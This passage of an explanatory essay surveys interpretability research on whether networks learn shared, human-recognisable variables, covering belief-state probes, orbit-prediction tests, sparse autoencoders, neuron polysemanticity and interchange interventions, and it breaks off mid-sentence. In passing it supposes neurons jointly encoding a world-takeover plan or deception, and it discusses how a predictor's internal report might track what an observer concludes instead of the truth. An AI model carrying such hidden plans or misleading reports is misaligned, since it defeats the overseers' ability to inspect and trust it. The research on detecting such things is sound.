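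Nielsen and colleagues simulated a similar pair. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.887 to 0.0001. They measured similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a matrix relates the two sets of lists exactly and 0 when they have no linear relation. This correlation never exceeded 0.001.

They also found a rearrangement like this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their distributions were not close despite the similar losses. This is evidence that equally good networks can differ inside, but it doesn't demonstrate the theorem in practice. In separate tests on artificial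 data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

As with Alice and Bob's natural latents, KL divergence causes trouble because it gives little weight to outcomes that are unlikely under both distributions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) from which each network calculates its probabilities. The distance is the mean squared difference between the two networks' logits, after subtracting each network's average logit for each input. If this distance is small enough, the networks' final layers must be approximately related by a matrix.

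A small KL divergence also guarantees a small logit distance under extra conditions. If neither network gives any token a probability below some τ, the squared distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. A weaker bound holds if only one of the networks meets this condition. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Real language models give most tokens far less than an equal share of the probability, which makes the multiplier even larger and the guarantee practically useless.

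The follow-up also tested what happens to human concepts when one network learns to imitate another. The teacher network classified artificial pictures of birds into 33 classes and had also learned 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The students imitated only its class predictions.

| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a linear rule for attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
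| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The student trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy on classes but lost nearly all of the attributes, judging by the 0.03 of them that guessing would get right. The comparison is partly confounded, because the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. Still, students kept much more of the attribute information when they were trained to match the scores of unlikely classes.

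These results complicate one piece of evidence for natural abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell cite work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) as a sign that modern networks largely converge on common representations. As Nielsen and colleagues point out, Huh's group found only limited convergence by the standard linear measures, and more when they measured whether the networks placed the same inputs near one another. Networks may represent the same things as similar even when no linear map converts one network's representations into another's.

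### Belief states

Because predictions leave so much open, we need experiments to find out what training produces. The clearest experiments use artificial sources of text whose hidden workings are known. A **belief state** lists the probability of each hidden state the source could be in, given everything observed so far. The term doesn't imply that a network has beliefs. Belief states are closely related to the predictive states described earlier, which use probabilities of future observations instead.

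Suppose the vault's lamp has either a tight or a loose connection. In each frame the lamp is dark with probability 0.2 if the connection is tight and 0.6 if it is loose. After the frame, the connection changes to the other state with probability 0.1. Both states are equally likely at first. If the first frame is dark, the update has two steps:

P(loose | dark) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

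P(loose at the next frame) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The belief state moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.7), and a second dark frame would move it to (0.2, 0.8). One can do both steps at once with a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ for each observation x. Entry (i, j) of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source, starting in state i, produces x and moves to state j. If η is the old belief state, the new one is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries.

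For the lamp, the probability that the next frame is dark determines the belief state, but this isn't true of every source. One counterexample is a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, with an unknown starting point. If the first two bits are 0 and 1, the next must be the random one. If they are 1 and 0, the next is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next bit has an even chance of being 0 in both cases, but the bit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A network trained only to predict the next bit would therefore do worse one step later if it treated the two cases as the same.

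### The fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states inside small transformers. The residual stream is a list of numbers, kept for each position in the text, that every layer reads from and adds to. Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces three kinds of token. Each of its belief states is a list of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. With repeated updating, these points form a fractal, with smaller copies of the pattern inside larger ones.

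They trained a transformer to predict the next token from Mess3 and recorded its activations for all possible inputs at every position. They then calculated the correct belief state for each input and used linear regression to find the best rule of the form

belief state ≈ W × activations + c

with the same matrix W and constants c for every input. When they applied the rule to the 64 numbers in the final residual stream, the resulting points reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004.

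Regression can find patterns by chance, particularly with 64 numbers to combine, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training as the error fell. A rule fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the middle of the triangle, although the target points still formed the same fractal.

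The results about identical predictions don't by themselves imply the fit. With three tokens, at most two of the final layer's 64 dimensions can affect the probabilities, so the diversity condition is far from met. The dimensions that affect them encode log probabilities, and a belief state is not in general a weighted sum of those.

The other source produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues found no good linear representation of these states in any single layer, but they found one when they combined the activations of all layers. Distances in this representation matched the true distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but matched the distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had therefore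 represented distinctions that matter only for later bits, although it had lost them by the final layer.

A network can predict perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Someone has since shown this by setting a transformer's weights by hand to solve the same task. The linear representation found in trained networks is therefore a finding about what training produces. Shai and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses the belief states to make its updates.

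### Which hidden states?

In these experiments the researchers already knew the hidden states, but infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce the same stream of tokens. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) study this problem with programs that move a robot around a grid. They trained a language model on text that gave each program's instructions and the grid before and after it ran, but never the grids in between.

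The text may not determine those intermediate grids. If the only example were a program that places a marker and then turns the robot right, the first instruction could instead mean "jump to a random location", and the second could mean "return, place a marker and turn right". Jin and Rinard call a hidden value "bound" if every mechanism under consideration that fits the training data gives it the same value, and "free" otherwise. If a network represents a free value correctly, its training must have favoured one explanation over others that fit equally well.

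They also propose a way to separate what the network has learned from what the rule for reading it has learned. They fit the same kind of rule to the true intermediate grids and to the grids that an alternative mechanism would produce. If the alternative is at least as easy to read under specified conditions, but the rule does better on the true grids, some of its success must come from the network's training. They found evidence of this, including for new sequences of actions. The method needs a plausible alternative to the true mechanism, which is hard to construct outside artificial settings. It isn't clear, for example, what text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb.

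Later work has studied how networks compute belief states and how they organise several at once. Exact updating proceeds one token at a time, whereas a transformer's attention combines information from many earlier positions together. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) started from this mismatch in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They found that attention in small transformers approximates the update in parallel, and that later parts of the network correct the approximation. This is better evidence than a regression fit that the network uses the representation, because it describes how the network produces the representation and what it then does with it.

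In *Neural Networks Leverage Nominally Quantum and Post-Quantum Representations* (2025), Paul Riechers and colleagues studied sources whose simplest description isn't an ordinary list of hidden states with probabilities. They found that ordinary networks represented the more compact mathematical description. This favours the idea that training leads to an efficient summary of what matters for the future, but the summary may not consist of states a person would list.

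*Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), by Shai and another group of colleagues, is more relevant to separating the diamond from the lamp. If a source has five independent parts with three hidden states each, a belief state over every combination needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate belief states for the parts need only 5 × 2 = 10. Separate belief states lose no information if the parts remain independent given the observations, but otherwise they omit the dependence between the parts. Transformers trained on artificial sources learned separate belief states when this lost no information, and represented each part in its own set of directions, at right angles to those for the other parts. Early in training, they also tended to use separate belief states even when this made their predictions worse. These results are encouraging for finding separate objects in a network,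 but the designers of these sources knew what the parts were, and real scenes seldom have parts this independent.

### Predicting orbits without Newton

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planets orbiting stars. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then tested whether it had learned anything like Newtonian mechanics.

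The method, called an inductive bias probe, trains the network a little further on new tasks whose answers depend on a proposed hidden state. For orbits, the state includes the planets' positions, velocities and masses. If the network already organises its inputs by this state, it should generalise from a few examples to other inputs according to that state, but the orbit network mostly did not.

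They also trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for simple formulas could not recover Newton's inverse-square law from them. It returned complicated, physically meaningless formulas that differed between samples of solar systems. The same program found Newton's law when given the predictions of a comparison model that had access to the true state.

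One objection is that nobody needs the force to predict an orbit. For a planet moving steadily around a circle centred on its star, each coordinate satisfies

xₜ₊₁ = 2cos(ω)xₜ − xₜ₋₁

where ω is the angle the planet covers between observations. A network can estimate cos(ω) from earlier positions and continue the pattern indefinitely without a mass or a force. Ellipses are harder, but Kepler could describe them before Newton explained them. Force is also a demanding target, because a light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, while the force on it is proportional to its mass. Acceleration would be a fairer test of what the positions imply.

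The other main objection is that poor results after the extra training show only that the force isn't easy to learn from the network's activations with the available examples. Some rule might still recover the force from those activations, and the original predictions might still depend on something equivalent to it.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how much the result depends on how the network is built and trained. They had the transformer predict positions as continuous quantities instead of tokens and added noise to its inputs during training. Given a long history of positions, it learned to fit ellipses, much as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it represented gravitational forces instead. So even for the same orbits, the variables inside a successful predictor can depend on how many past positions it receives.

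Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on moves in the board game Othello. When one of these networks reconstructed the wrong board, that board often had the same legal next moves as the correct one. This appears to conflict with the network that distinguished between belief states with the same next-bit prediction. But in that network, the distinctions were spread across several layers and missing from the last one, so a test that relies mainly on what is easy to learn at the output could miss them.

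The belief-state and orbit experiments are compatible if training favours variables that distinguish one possible future from another, in whatever form suits the architecture. Belief states distinguish futures by definition. An ellipse and a planet's position on it also distinguish them, so a network can predict orbits without the variables a physicist would use to explain them. For the vault, it is therefore more reasonable to search the activations for the lamp's connection or the position of a visible diamond than for the position of a diamond that a screen will hide for the rest of the video. An efficient predictor may never calculate the hidden diamond's position.

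## Finding variables inside the network and testing that it uses them

In practice, researchers would start with an internal signal and check it against the conditions, as Wentworth said of Llama. A signal is a number researchers can read from the network's activations as it runs, such as one neuron's output or a weighted sum of many neurons' outputs.

The conditions concern only the information a signal contains, so they cannot show how the network computes or uses that signal. The review *Natural Abstractions* criticised the theory for having no results about how a network would encode an abstraction. *Results don’t discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* quotes the review's view that finding out what activations mean in the world is deeply intertwined with working out how the network computes. We usually understand a network's inputs, so we can test guesses about what later activations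 mean by following what the network does with those inputs. We therefore need to test a signal once on the probabilities and again on the computation.

### A procedure for testing a signal

1. Propose a signal, and write down what it should stand for before testing it.
2. Choose the observables, for example two blocks of footage with a gap between them.
3. Draw fresh samples from the predictor and estimate the mediation and redundancy errors.
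4. Change the signal while the network runs, and check whether the predictions change as the proposed latent says they should.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with control signals, such as random directions in the activations and signals from an untrained copy of the network.

Fresh samples matter because methods for finding signals return so many candidates that some will look good by chance. If a method returns 131,072 candidates, and an irrelevant one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking good on the first set of samples, about 131 irrelevant candidates will look good. Nearly all of them will fail on a second set.

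The observables don't have to cover everything the predictor forecasts. An exchange in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper settled that the mediator theorem needs only two observables, regardless of how the others behave. A tester can therefore use the pair of blocks with the smallest errors, as long as they choose the pair on one set of samples and measure its errors on another.

Step 3 is easier than usual for a predictor that works from left to right. If we read the signal at the end of the first block, it is a function of X₁ alone, so H(Λ|X₁) is zero. The mediation error is then I(X₁;X₂) − I(Λ;X₂), and the total error is

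I(X₁;X₂) − H(Λ) + 2H(Λ|X₂)

A constant has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), so the signal improves on a constant by H(Λ) − 2H(Λ|X₂). This is positive only if the second block supplies more than half of the information in the signal. The formula does not contain I(X₁;X₂), so we can rank signals without estimating how much information two long blocks of video share. We still need that estimate to measure how much of the dependence the best signal leaves unexplained. Activations are continuous, so we have to round each signal to a limited number of values before computing these entropies.

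For the possibly flawed diamond, with five frames in each block, three signals that a network might compute from the first block give these results in bits:

| Signal | H(Λ) | H(Λ\|X₂) | Improvement on a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether most of the five frames show a flaw | 1 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Whether the fifth frame shows a flaw | 1 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Whether an odd number of frames show a flaw | 1 | 0.92 | −0.85 |

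The blocks share 0.92 bits, so the majority has a total error of only about 0.13 bits. The copy of the fifth frame is hardly better than a constant.

Few signals in a real network would do as well as the majority does here, because real blocks of footage share many things. In the two-frame video with a flaw and a stain, the flaw is perfectly redundant, but it doesn't account for the 1 bit the frames share about the stain. It seems sensible to test single signals mainly for redundancy and to test mediation on a whole collection of them. A signal that passes the redundancy test is still useful, because any natural latent that exists determines it.

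Wentworth and Lorell expect limited capacity to favour natural latents. If they are right, the best places to look for natural latents are where the network's bandwidth is limited, but transformers have few such places. Llama 3 8B keeps 65,536 numbers for each token it reads, all available to later positions, although identifying a token takes at most 17 bits. The network could therefore carry the whole text forward without summarising it.

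### Probes

A probe is a simple rule, usually a weighted sum, that researchers fit to predict a labelled property from activations. The vault's owner could label some videos "flawed" and others "not flawed", then fit a probe to tell them apart.

The main problem with probes is that they also find information the network doesn't use. Suppose an untrained network mixes the five frames x into five activations h = Rx, where R is a matrix of random numbers. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so some weighted sum of the activations gives the exact number of frames that show a flaw. A probe could find this sum and score perfectly, even though the network has learned nothing about diamonds and would make useless forecasts.

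A trained network can pass information along in the same way. A probe is therefore more convincing if it does much better on the trained network than on an untrained copy, and if the same kind of probe fails when researchers assign the labels at random. Neither comparison tests whether the trained network's forecasts depend on the information the probe extracts.

The labels cause the same problem for probes as for ARC's reporters, since a probe might find either the diamond's presence or what a person watching the video would conclude. The redundancy test won't distinguish the two if both appear in every block of footage.

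### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of features, with only a few features active at a time. An encoder turns the activations a into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and a decoder D turns the list back into an approximation of a. A common version minimises

‖a − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where the first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises using many features. The list z is usually much longer than a, in the hope that a network stores more concepts than it has activations and uses few of them on any one input.

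Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of autoencoder. Autoencoders that use the penalty above were more stable than the newer TopK kind, which keeps a fixed number of the largest features, even when both had equally many active features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an autoencoder's behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

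Paulo and Belrose infer that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Wentworth and Lorell cite sparse autoencoder work as evidence that networks contain concepts people recognise, so this weakens one of the observations behind the theory. People may recognise the individual features, but if 70% of them change with the seed, they can't all be the network's own variables.

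The result is less damaging to natural latents themselves. The conditions do not determine how to divide a latent into parts, so two autoencoders could divide the same information differently and have few matching features. The 30% figure compares features one at a time and doesn't measure how much the whole sets have in common. One could measure that by predicting each feature of one autoencoder from all the features of the other. Two good natural latents over the same blocks must each determine the other to within a small error. If both sets appeared to be good natural latents but didn't determine each other this closely, at least one estimate of their errors would be wrong.

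More training cannot fix every ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every video of the diamond also shows its pedestal, training does not push the autoencoder to store them as two features. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond but leave the pedestal would separate them, but the training data may not include one.

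Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and obtained features that look interpretable. The text may have sparse structure that random weights preserve, or the random network may introduce such structure. Either way, a tester who finds a feature that responds to diamonds should check how many equally good features the same method finds in an untrained network.

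### Single neurons

The simplest candidates are the network's own neurons, which don't depend on any autoencoder's random seed. For years, most researchers thought neurons were unsuitable because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to apparently unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts, because those concepts rarely occur together.

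On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view, which he had helped establish, in an essay called *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. The image model InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which became a standard example of arbitrary packing. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

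The essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter thezvi, offers an alternative explanation called "recursive generalization". A neuron starts with one function and gains related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali, until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". He thinks people often call a neuron polysemantic because they haven't yet found the right description of it.

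In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Counting poles is more generous than counting neurons, because a neuron with one job on each side counts as two successes. If the two sides were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job on both sides, and those two jobs could still differ.

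People have compared the 90% with a much lower figure from 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata has since examined a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, but the criterion has changed. In 2023 an explanation had to predict how strongly the neuron would respond, whereas a neuron now counts as having one main meaning even if it also has several offshoots that its description doesn't predict. Mowshowitz also warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly.

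Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has made this objection more generally. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he found the work interesting but thought the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the audit as preliminary, with a technical companion paper to follow.

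Nanda's complaint seems right about the percentages. Anyone who can study a neuron's strongest examples for as long as they like before choosing a description will usually find one that fits. The V shape is more convincing than most descriptions because it also predicts which images won't activate the neuron. The audit would be stronger if someone wrote each description first, used it to predict activations on new text, and reported how much of the variance it explained, including among weak activations.

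Nanda also worries that neurons could do things together that they don't do alone, even if every neuron had one job. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires along with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Cammarata replies that each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, so understanding accumulates, as in a crossword. He thinks it may be easier to understand the whole network than to search it for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of smaller parts that nobody has named.

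A neuron with a clear function may have little to do with natural latents. The "pr" neuron helps predict the rest of a word, but a reader of the next chapter couldn't tell whether it had just fired, so it fails the redundancy condition over large blocks. Its average activation over a block might come closer to meeting it, if some authors or subjects use more words with "pr". The slowly changing features of a text, such as its language or topic, are more promising candidates.

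### Moving a signal from one run to another

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses a signal by giving one run the value that the signal had in another. Suppose a signal in the vault's predictor appears to stand for the diamond's condition. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on video A, in which all five frames show a flaw. The predictor gives the next frame a 0.90 chance of showing one.
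2. Run it on video B, in which no frame shows a flaw. The chance is now 0.10. Record the signal's value.
3. Run video A again, but replace the signal with its value from video B and leave the other activations at that point alone. The later layers then compute the forecast as usual.
4. Compare the new forecast with the one the latent implies. The chance of a flaw should fall from 0.90 to 0.10, and forecasts about the wall and the lamp should stay the same.

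If the signal is a direction u of length 1 in the activations, and h_A and h_B are the activations in the two runs, the replacement is

h_A + (u·h_B − u·h_A) u

This changes the activations only along u. Because the new value comes from a real run, the tester doesn't have to guess which number represents "not flawed".

The network has seen only some frames, so the signal should encode the probability of a flaw, as in the belief-state experiments. If three of the five frames in video B show a flaw, the diamond is flawed with probability 0.9, and the forecast after the replacement should be 0.82. This test is stricter because a signal that only switched the forecast between 0.90 and 0.10 would fail it.

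Researchers usually report interchange accuracy, the share of pairs in which the new output is the one that the proposed variable implies. This figure is easy to inflate. If 5% of plans involve a screen, two randomly chosen plans differ in whether they involve one only 9.5% of the time. A signal that does nothing would have an accuracy of 90.5%, because the output should not change in the other pairs. It is better to report accuracy only for pairs that differ, and to use pairs that agree as a separate check for side effects.

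In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger used interchange interventions to study how language models retrieve a name from a list. A model that has read "Ann loves pie", among other sentences like it, can answer "Who loves pie?" It might find Ann through her position in the list, through the word "pie", or through a direct pointer to "Ann". In ordinary use, all three give the same answer. The researchers chose pairs of inputs for which the three would give different answers after the intervention, so they could tell from the model's answer which one it had relied on.

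Earlier work on short lists had found strong evidence for position alone. Across nine models and ten tasks, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position became unreliable in the middle of longer lists, and that the models compensated by using the other two signals. A causal model that combined all three had 95% agreement with the language models' next-token distributions. A signal for position would have passed a test on short lists, so an owner who tests a signal only on simple plans learns little about how the predictor handles complicated ones.

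### How these tests mislead

An intervention can change the forecast through a signal that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 when the video shows a flaw and −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the forecast, but it is 0 on every normal input. The activations are (1, 0) in video A and (−1, 0) in video B. Replacing A's component along the direction u = (1, 1)/√2 with B's changes A's activations to (0, −1). The second activation is no longer 0, so the forecast changes, perhaps in the way the tester hoped, even though the network normally uses neither activation to forecast a flaw.

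Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023. A tester can look for it by checking whether the new activations ever occur in normal runs. Here they don't, because the second activation is always 0 in those runs. The tester can also split u into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then repeat the intervention with only the first part. Here that part has the same value in both videos, so replacing it changes nothing.

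The opposite mistake is to conclude that the network doesn't use a variable because changing one copy of it had little or no effect. This mistake is especially likely with natural latents, since every piece of the observations contains them. If the replacement changes only what the network stored about the fifth frame of video A, the other four frames still indicate a flaw, and the forecast falls only from 0.900 to 0.899. The tester has to replace the signal at every position where the network stores it. Later layers can also partly compensate for a removed component, so a small effect from removing it is weak evidence that the network wasn't using it.

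Another danger arises when researchers search for the signal instead of testing a direction that a probe has already found. They can train a map from the activations to new coordinates so that replacing one coordinate has the desired effect. If the map is flexible enough, the search nearly always succeeds. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues tried this on a task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With nonlinear maps, they reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

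They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Most researchers use only linear maps, which makes accidental success less likely, but this relies on the network storing its variables linearly. The two-activation example shows that a linear map can mislead too. Running the same search on an untrained network is therefore an essential control. If the search does nearly as well there, the map is probably performing the computation that the tester meant to attribute to the network.

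### A warning about language models

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell present their theorems as a starting point for further theoretical and empirical work, and report no test of the conditions on a trained network. In the comments below the paper, a reader asked whether they had tried to implement an algorithm, based on the proof, that would translate one agent's latents into another's. The reply addressed the reader's understanding of the theorem but not the question about implementation. Kirchner's experiments came close to the procedure described here, but he used condensation's score instead of the natural latent conditions.

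In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, another reader asked how the theory would lead to uses in AI safety. An unsigned reply said that anyone trying to apply any of this directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency. Wentworth or Lorell evidently wrote the reply, because it describes the research as what "we" are doing and refers to The Plan, Wentworth's research agenda.

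The comment describes a strategy more than it makes an argument. The researchers want to work out the core of a theory of agency first, then put it into practice, and only then choose applications with some idea of what they are doing. They might use AI to speed up the research later, but this possibility barely affects their present decisions. Nobody in the discussion challenged the warning or asked for the reasons behind it.

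A language model's distribution is over texts, so two halves of a document share things like its language, its topic and its author's habits. If both halves mention a diamond, they share that too, but only as a subject of the text, which may be fiction. Someone who found a natural latent there and took it for the model's belief about a real diamond would be confused. This objection is weaker for a predictor of camera footage, because a real diamond causes the pixels.

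The warning is also hard to reconcile with Wentworth's answer about Llama, unless the check on a signal is modest. Testing whether a signal carries what two blocks of text share, and whether the forecasts depend on it, requires no theory of agency. Going on to claim that the test had found what the model believes, wants or means would be the kind of direct application that the comment warns against.

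Another comment in the same discussion described how a successful signal could help the owner. Suppose the theorem's conditions hold between a person and an AI system for some future observations, and the system then gathers evidence about them that the person never sees. In principle, the person can still work out the value of their concept from the system's latent, without looking at the observations. The reply agreed, but added that new evidence is the kind of change that could make the person's and the system's predictions diverge. The commenter thought a more basic difficulty was that people often care about things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near determining, as with the diamond behind the screen.

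## Judging whether people can understand the latents

A latent can meet the conditions, appear in the network's activations and control the forecast, but still mean nothing to the owner. The videos in which its value is high may seem to have nothing in common. For example, each pixel in a camera's sensor is slightly more or less sensitive than its neighbours, which leaves a faint fixed pattern in every picture the camera takes. Forensic investigators use this pattern to identify which camera took a photograph. Any large block of footage reveals the pattern, so a natural latent over the vault's footage would have to include it. But the pattern consists of millions of numbers, nobody can see it by eye, and nobody has a word for any particular pattern.

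### Why people might recognise a latent anyway

The argument that most useful latents will be recognisable has several steps, and only one of them is a theorem.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| People and the predictor model much the same world, so they give the same probabilities to some set of observations, divided in the same way | Empirical, and at best approximately true |
| Those observations have a natural latent | Empirical, but one can test it by sampling from the predictor |
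| Anyone whose hidden variables explain all the dependence between the pieces can work out the latent from them | Theorem |
| People's hidden variables do explain all of it | Empirical |
| Brains and networks both favour small summaries that one can recover from many places | Empirical, with plausible reasons but no proof |
| People have a word for the latent, or could learn one from a few examples | Empirical |

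The sensor pattern fails at the first step, because people watching a video have no expectations about the exact brightness of each pixel. The argument is more likely to hold for observations at the level of detail that people notice.

The best support for the last step is how quickly children learn words. Wentworth's counting argument shows that a child must start with very few candidate meanings compared with all the ways of sorting images, but the number could still be large. Suppose each candidate covers one in a thousand of the things a child sees, and a parent points to two apples chosen at random. A candidate unrelated to apples includes both with a probability of one in a million, so the child could start with a million such candidates and on average only one would survive. (Related candidates, such as "fruit", survive more often, so the child needs some other reason to reject them.)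 Two learners could each have a list short enough for quick learning, yet have few candidates in common.

### Do separately trained models converge?

If the world leads learners to the same concepts, separately trained networks should come to resemble one another. Huh and colleagues, whose 2024 work Wentworth and Lorell cite, call this the platonic representation hypothesis. They propose that as networks improve, their representations converge, whatever their architecture or type of data, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality.

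Their main measure counts the neighbours that two networks share. They gave pictures to a vision network and the matching captions to a language model. For each item, they listed the ten others that each network placed closest, and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap grew as the language models improved, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours out of ten, so the agreement was far above chance but far from complete.

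Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why bigger networks can score as more similar without being more similar. One is width, the number of activations in a layer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares all the pairwise similarities between items at once. If two networks each have d activations per item, all unrelated random numbers, their raw CKA over n items is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 for layers of 1,024 activations and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. The expected chance overlap between two networks' lists of an item's k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

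The other reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each give 576 comparisons, so even unrelated networks will have a few that score well by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the items in one network, which destroys any real correspondence, and recalculating the score many times. A score counts only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. If researchers report the best of 576 comparisons, they must also take the best of 576 after each shuffle. With this correction, the networks still agreed on which items are neighbours, but most of their agreement on how close the items are, as measured by CKA, disappeared.

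Later papers dispute how much this result rules out. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour lists and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

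*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a finding that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained networks had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The similarity between trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems that the models got wrong. The paper concludes that learning makes representations less alike, but this doesn't seem to rule out shared concepts. Untrained networks mostly mix their inputs at random, so much of what they share is probably the input itself. Training could reduce that similarity while also giving each network a variable for diamonds.

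Researchers still disagree widely about the evidence as a whole. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation, and recommends testing what representations do when a model performs a task.

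That request seems right, because even perfect agreement on neighbours would not guarantee that two networks share a concept. Suppose both group pictures by scene, so the nearest neighbours of any picture of the vault are other pictures of the vault. One network also records whether the diamond has a flaw, but in activations too small to change which pictures are nearest. The neighbour lists then match exactly, even though the other network does not record the flaw.

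There is also less evidence about the cases closest to the vault. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), little work has examined convergence among models that predict the results of actions. Evidence about people can come from comparing networks with brain recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the common representation, larger models and models trained on more tasks or several types of data should match brain activity better. But a network could match someone's brain activity in ways that person couldn't put into words.

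### Variables that a language model can put into words

With a language model, one can look directly for internal variables that come with a word attached. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated

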